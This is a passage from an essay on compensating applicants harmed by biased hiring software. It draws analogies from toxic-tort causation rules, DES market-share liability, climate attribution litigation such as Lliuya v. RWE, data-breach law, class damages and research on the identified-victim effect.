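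Since 1986, a federal law has delayed the start of state deadlines for suing over many injuries from hazardous substances until the victim knows, or should know, what caused the injury. The same rule would be easy to apply to hiring. An applicant usually has 180 or 300 days to complain to the EEOC, depending on the state. Courts generally count from the day she learns of the rejection, even if she doesn't know software was involved.

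It is harder to prove that a chemical caused a particular person's illness. In the 1980s, courts increasingly turned to epidemiology, which compares how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people. Saad's *Attribution for Climate Torts* quotes one court's example, in which 10 in 1,000 women with breast implants get breast cancer and 5 in 1,000 without them do, a relative risk of 2. Only a relative risk above 2 makes it more likely than not that the implants caused a given woman's cancer, by the same arithmetic as for a rejected applicant, so many courts require the risk to have at least doubled.

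Courts disagree about when to require evidence of a doubled risk. Some require it to show that a substance can cause a disease at all. Others accept a smaller increase for that purpose and require doubling only to show that the substance made a particular claimant ill. Even the more lenient version would work badly in hiring, because a screen that would reject most applicants even without bias cannot double its rejection rate.

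With a few diseases, the diagnosis is enough to identify a victim. Mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, almost never occurs without exposure to asbestos, so patients do not need the doubled-risk test. The nearest equivalent in hiring is an explicit rule, such as the age limits iTutorGroup allegedly used.

Someone who knows which substance caused an illness may still not know who made it. Some women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, developed a rare cancer as young adults. By then they often could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a victim sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it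 had not made the pills the victim's mother took. A company with 20% of sales would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award. It might not have made the pills that harmed that victim, but over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

Saad notes that the highest courts of Wisconsin, Washington, New York and Florida also adopted market-share liability for DES. Courts have mostly refused to extend it to asbestos, because there were too many suppliers and some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others.

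Market-share liability helps people who can't identify which company's product harmed them, and rejected applicants seldom have that problem. A DES daughter knew that the drug had made her ill but not who had sold it. The woman who scored 69 could find out from the chain's records who built the screen, but she couldn't find out whether its bias was the reason she didn't get an interview. Hiring models also differ from one another more than DES pills did. The doctrine might help in the rare case where several vendors' products shared a flaw and an employer had destroyed the records of which one it used.

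A proposal in a 1984 article on mass exposure by the legal scholar David Rosenberg fits better. He argued that a polluter should pay each patient in proportion to the probability that it caused the illness. If a factory's chemical raised the number of cancers in a town from 500 to 600, the factory would pay each of the 600 patients a sixth of their losses. Under the doubled-risk test, it would pay nobody. Courts have rarely gone this far in disease cases, but the judge in the New York firefighters' case did something very similar for lost jobs. In this respect, discrimination law has gone further than the law on toxic exposure.

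Settlements can compensate people without proof of causation. In 1984, the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, agreed to pay veterans $180 million, although the evidence that it had caused their illnesses was weak. The judge directed most of the money to totally disabled veterans and the families of those who had died, without requiring them to show that the herbicide was responsible. About 52,000 received an average of $3,800. A fund for rejected job applicants could also use hardship as its test and favour people who had been out of work longest. Hardship is easier to document than causation, but such a fund would pay little to an applicant who quickly found a slightly worse job.

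Some American states also make polluters pay for check-ups for people who were exposed but are not yet ill. The equivalent for a biased hiring screen would be a free reassessment for everyone it had rejected. This would cost an employer far less than back pay.

### Climate damage

A flood might have happened without climate change, and countless people and companies have contributed to climate change. Attribution science tries to measure how much human emissions changed an event and how much each emitter contributed. *Applying Attribution* (Kysar and Soparkar, 2023), written for judges, explains how lawyers might use the results.

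Scientists run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the gases people have added, then compare how often an event occurs. Saad gives the example of the heatwave in India and Pakistan in March 2022. Such a heatwave would have occurred about once in 3,000 years without human influence and once in 100 years with it, so the risk is 30 times as high. By the formula used for rejected applicants, the chance that human emissions made the difference is about 97%. Climate change made Australia's 2019–20 fire season about 30% more likely, which gives a chance of only 23%.

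These results depend on how well the models represent the climate, because "we do not have repeated samples of the world", as one group of researchers put it. A stored hiring model is better evidence, because only the corrected version is hypothetical.

Researchers assign responsibility to individual companies by adding up their emissions. Kysar and Soparkar cite a study that traced nearly two-thirds of the carbon dioxide emitted since the 1750s to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. As Saad explains, the study attributes the gases from burning petrol to the company that produced it, not the driver. Scientific evidence cannot settle whether that is fair, just as rerunning a hiring model cannot settle how to divide the blame between its vendor and deployer.

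Saúl Luciano Lliuya's case against the German energy company RWE tested whether a court would accept this chain of evidence. Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, where glacial meltwater is filling a lake above the town. In 2015 he sued RWE for 0.38% of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, or roughly €17,000, because that was roughly the company's share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

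On 28 May 2025, an appeals court in Hamm dismissed the claim but rejected several of RWE's main defences. The judges held that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law, even for damage abroad. RWE had argued that its share of emissions was too small to matter. The court compared that share with other emitters' shares instead of the world total, and found it substantial. It also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that the permits for its power stations did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his house.

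Lliuya lost because court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood threatening his house within 30 years at only 1%. He wanted to multiply that figure by between two and four to allow for how warming affects the stability of the mountainsides, but the court considered even the higher figure too low. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the court's remarks on liability are not binding, and argues that the ruling may matter less for future cases than supporters claim.

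Other claimants are relying on it anyway. In December 2025, 39 Pakistani farmers sued RWE and the cement company Heidelberg Materials over the 2022 floods, according to ECCHR's *Pakistani farmers take climate justice fight against RWE and Heidelberg Materials* (2026). Their losses have already happened, so they avoid the problem that defeated Lliuya's claim. But at that time no court had ordered a company to pay for harm from its global emissions, according to Arab News' *From Pakistan to Europe, climate-hit communities take big polluters to court*.

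Burman (2022), in *A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?*, argues that precise attribution can even hurt claimants. It shows that each company caused only a tiny part of any loss, so the loss would have happened without that company. It also reduces the uncertainty about who caused the harm, which led courts to relax their rules in other fields. Burman suggests asking whether a company's emissions were a necessary part of some set of causes that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose a sea wall fails once the water has risen 30 centimetres, and 40 emitters have each added one centimetre. The wall would still have failed if any one of them had emitted nothing, but each belongs to a group of 30 that was just enough to make it fail. Each would then pay in proportion to its contribution.

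This test could be useful for algorithmic monoculture. If ten employers use the same biased screen and a woman stays unemployed for a year, each employer can say that the other nine would have kept her out of work anyway. Under the test, a court could treat all ten rejections as causes and make each employer pay part of her lost wages. She would not need the test to sue over a single rejection, because one vendor and one employer usually caused it on their own.

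American climate lawsuits also accuse oil companies of misleading the public. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the court heard a case in October 2026 that could decide whether more than two dozen such lawsuits proceed. A deception claim can depend less on which company caused which flood. Regulators already use the same approach against AI companies. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision of falsely advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The agency did not have to find anyone the software had misidentified.

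### Data breaches

People whose data a company loses usually find out because the company has to tell them. California passed the first American law requiring such notices in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. This is probably the most useful requirement that hiring law could borrow. A similar law could require a vendor that finds its model is biased to have its customers notify everyone the model rejected. But a company may notice a break-in without looking for it, whereas it will rarely notice bias unless it tests for it. The law would therefore have to require testing as well, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look for bias.

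Notice of a breach does not prove an injury, because the thief may never use the stolen data. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether the risk of misuse is enough for standing to sue. In 2015, the Seventh Circuit allowed customers of the department store Neiman Marcus to sue after a hack exposed about 350,000 cards. About 9,200 had already been used fraudulently, and the judges saw no reason for hackers to steal the numbers other than to misuse them. In 2017, the Fourth Circuit ruled that veterans whose medical records were on a laptop stolen from a hospital could not sue, because there was no evidence that the thief wanted the records. Since *TransUnion*, risk alone has not been enough to sue for damages, though some courts count the time or money people spend protecting themselves as an injury.

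European courts are more generous to claimants. In 2023, after hackers had published the Bulgarian tax agency's data on millions of people, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage under the GDPR. In 2024, in a case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court ruled that merely losing control of personal data is damage. The judges suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate.

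Treating risk as an injury would help people whom a biased system has scored but not yet rejected. Pymetrics, for example, kept applicants' game results and reused them for most of a year. Recognizing risk would do little for the woman who scored 69, since she has already lost an interview and needs to prove why. Similarly, a data theft victim whose card details leaked from three companies may be unable to show which leak led to a fraudulent charge.

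Even a large settlement may pay each person little. A breach at the credit agency Equifax in 2017 exposed the data of about 147 million people. The company offered up to $125 in cash to those who already had credit monitoring, but initially set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full.

### Small overcharges

Lawyers usually combine claims over small overcharges. If a company has added a wrongful fee to each bill, its records show whom to repay and how much. The calculation is harder when a cartel or a hidden fee has raised prices throughout a market. An expert must estimate what customers would otherwise have paid, much as an expert in a hiring case estimates which applicants a fair screening process would have passed.

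British competition law allows a tribunal to award a total sum to a class without calculating each member's loss. Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, used it to sue Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people, arguing that the fees shops paid on card transactions had raised prices for everyone. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the tribunal could distribute an award without matching it to individual losses. Merricks had sought about £14 billion, but the case settled for £200 million. That is about £4 per person, though people who claim can receive more because most people will not claim.

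Awarding damages to a group as a whole would suit cases of biased hiring screens, since the size of the group's loss is easier to prove than who suffered it. American employment law makes this difficult because it lets an employer contest each person's back pay. Legislators could change that, but they would have reason to hesitate. Paying everyone £4 when some people lost £2 and others £6 is only slightly unfair, but equal payments would be much less fair if some applicants had lost a year's wages and others nothing.

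Courts use the term *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", for payments to a related cause like those in the Google privacy settlement. They took the idea from charity law. A settlement can instead lower future prices. After a 1967 ruling allowed passengers to sue together over inflated taxi fares in Los Angeles, the Yellow Cab company settled by charging less for a time. Regular passengers recovered some of their money, but newcomers also benefited, and people who had moved away got nothing.

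The closest equivalent in hiring would be to give extra interviews to women who apply in the future. Unlike a cheaper taxi ride, this could itself lead to a claim of disparate treatment, so paying for a better screening tool would be safer.

### Borrowing from environmental law

Most of these devices help people sue. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argues that private claims are not enough, because AI can damage interests a whole society shares. A biased facial recognition system harms the people it misidentifies, but everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally. Individuals may fail to protect that interest because they do not know about the harm, have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, or have consented in exchange for a service.

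Environmental law faced the same problem, and Smuha proposes borrowing three of its solutions. The EU requires an assessment of the environmental effects of major projects such as motorways, and the public can comment on it. Smuha would require a similar public assessment before an authority adopts an AI system that could affect society's interests. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about pollution, and Smuha wants a public body to do the same for the effects of AI. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Smuha would create similar rights for AI in the public sector and would consider extending them to some private systems. People could use these rights without showing that they had been harmed.

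Public information is the most promising of these ideas for algorithmic bias. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. Some of that drop came from changes in how companies counted, and some would have happened anyway, but neighbours and journalists could still compare factories. Smuha acknowledges that damage to something as abstract as the rule of law is harder to measure than air pollution. Pass rates for men and women are easy to measure, however, so the proposal suits hiring discrimination better than some of the harms it was designed for.

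Public participation would transfer less well. People who live beside a planned motorway know it will affect them, but nobody knows who will apply for a job next year. Existing employees can speak up for applicants only to some extent. In Germany, works councils have a say in the use of AI to select people, but they represent a company's staff, which does not include the applicants the software rejects.

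Parts of European equality law already allow court cases without individual harm, as in *Feryn*. The Aarhus Convention is less open than it appears in Smuha's summary, since countries may limit some challenges to people with a sufficient interest, although environmental organisations can qualify automatically. American federal courts derive the injury requirement from the Constitution, so Congress could not simply copy the European approach, but state courts have more freedom.

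Smuha assessed the draft AI Act of April 2021, which gave the public no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act lets any person or organisation complain, whether or not they have suffered harm. It does not let them challenge a company in court, and it does not require the company to consult them before it uses a system. Smuha also did not examine where environmental law falls short. For example, officials can consult the public about a harmful project and then approve it anyway, and they could do the same with software.

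### Whether people care less about unnamed victims

New rights and public funds need political support, which may be harder to win for victims whom nobody can name. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1968 essay that strangers will send money if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. But if a lack of tax revenue makes hospitals slightly worse and a few more patients die, hardly anyone will react to these deaths, which Schelling called statistical.

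Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested a narrow version of this idea in 2003. In a laboratory game, each player received $10 and some then lost it. Players who kept their money could share it with a player who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if they had already drawn the number than if they were about to draw it. In a second experiment, people donated towards a house for a poor family without learning who the family was. They gave more if the charity had already chosen the family than if it had yet to choose.

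Later research suggests that the effect is small. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The effect was stronger when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph.

An attempt to replicate a related and better-known experiment failed. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they found no such difference. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, which may partly explain the result. But Maier, Wong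 and Feldman also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had combined and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published.

These experiments measured gifts to people in need, so we can infer little from them about how judges award compensation or how legislators choose what to regulate. They also give little reason to think that public indifference to unnamed victims, rather than missing evidence, explains why so few people harmed by biased software receive anything.
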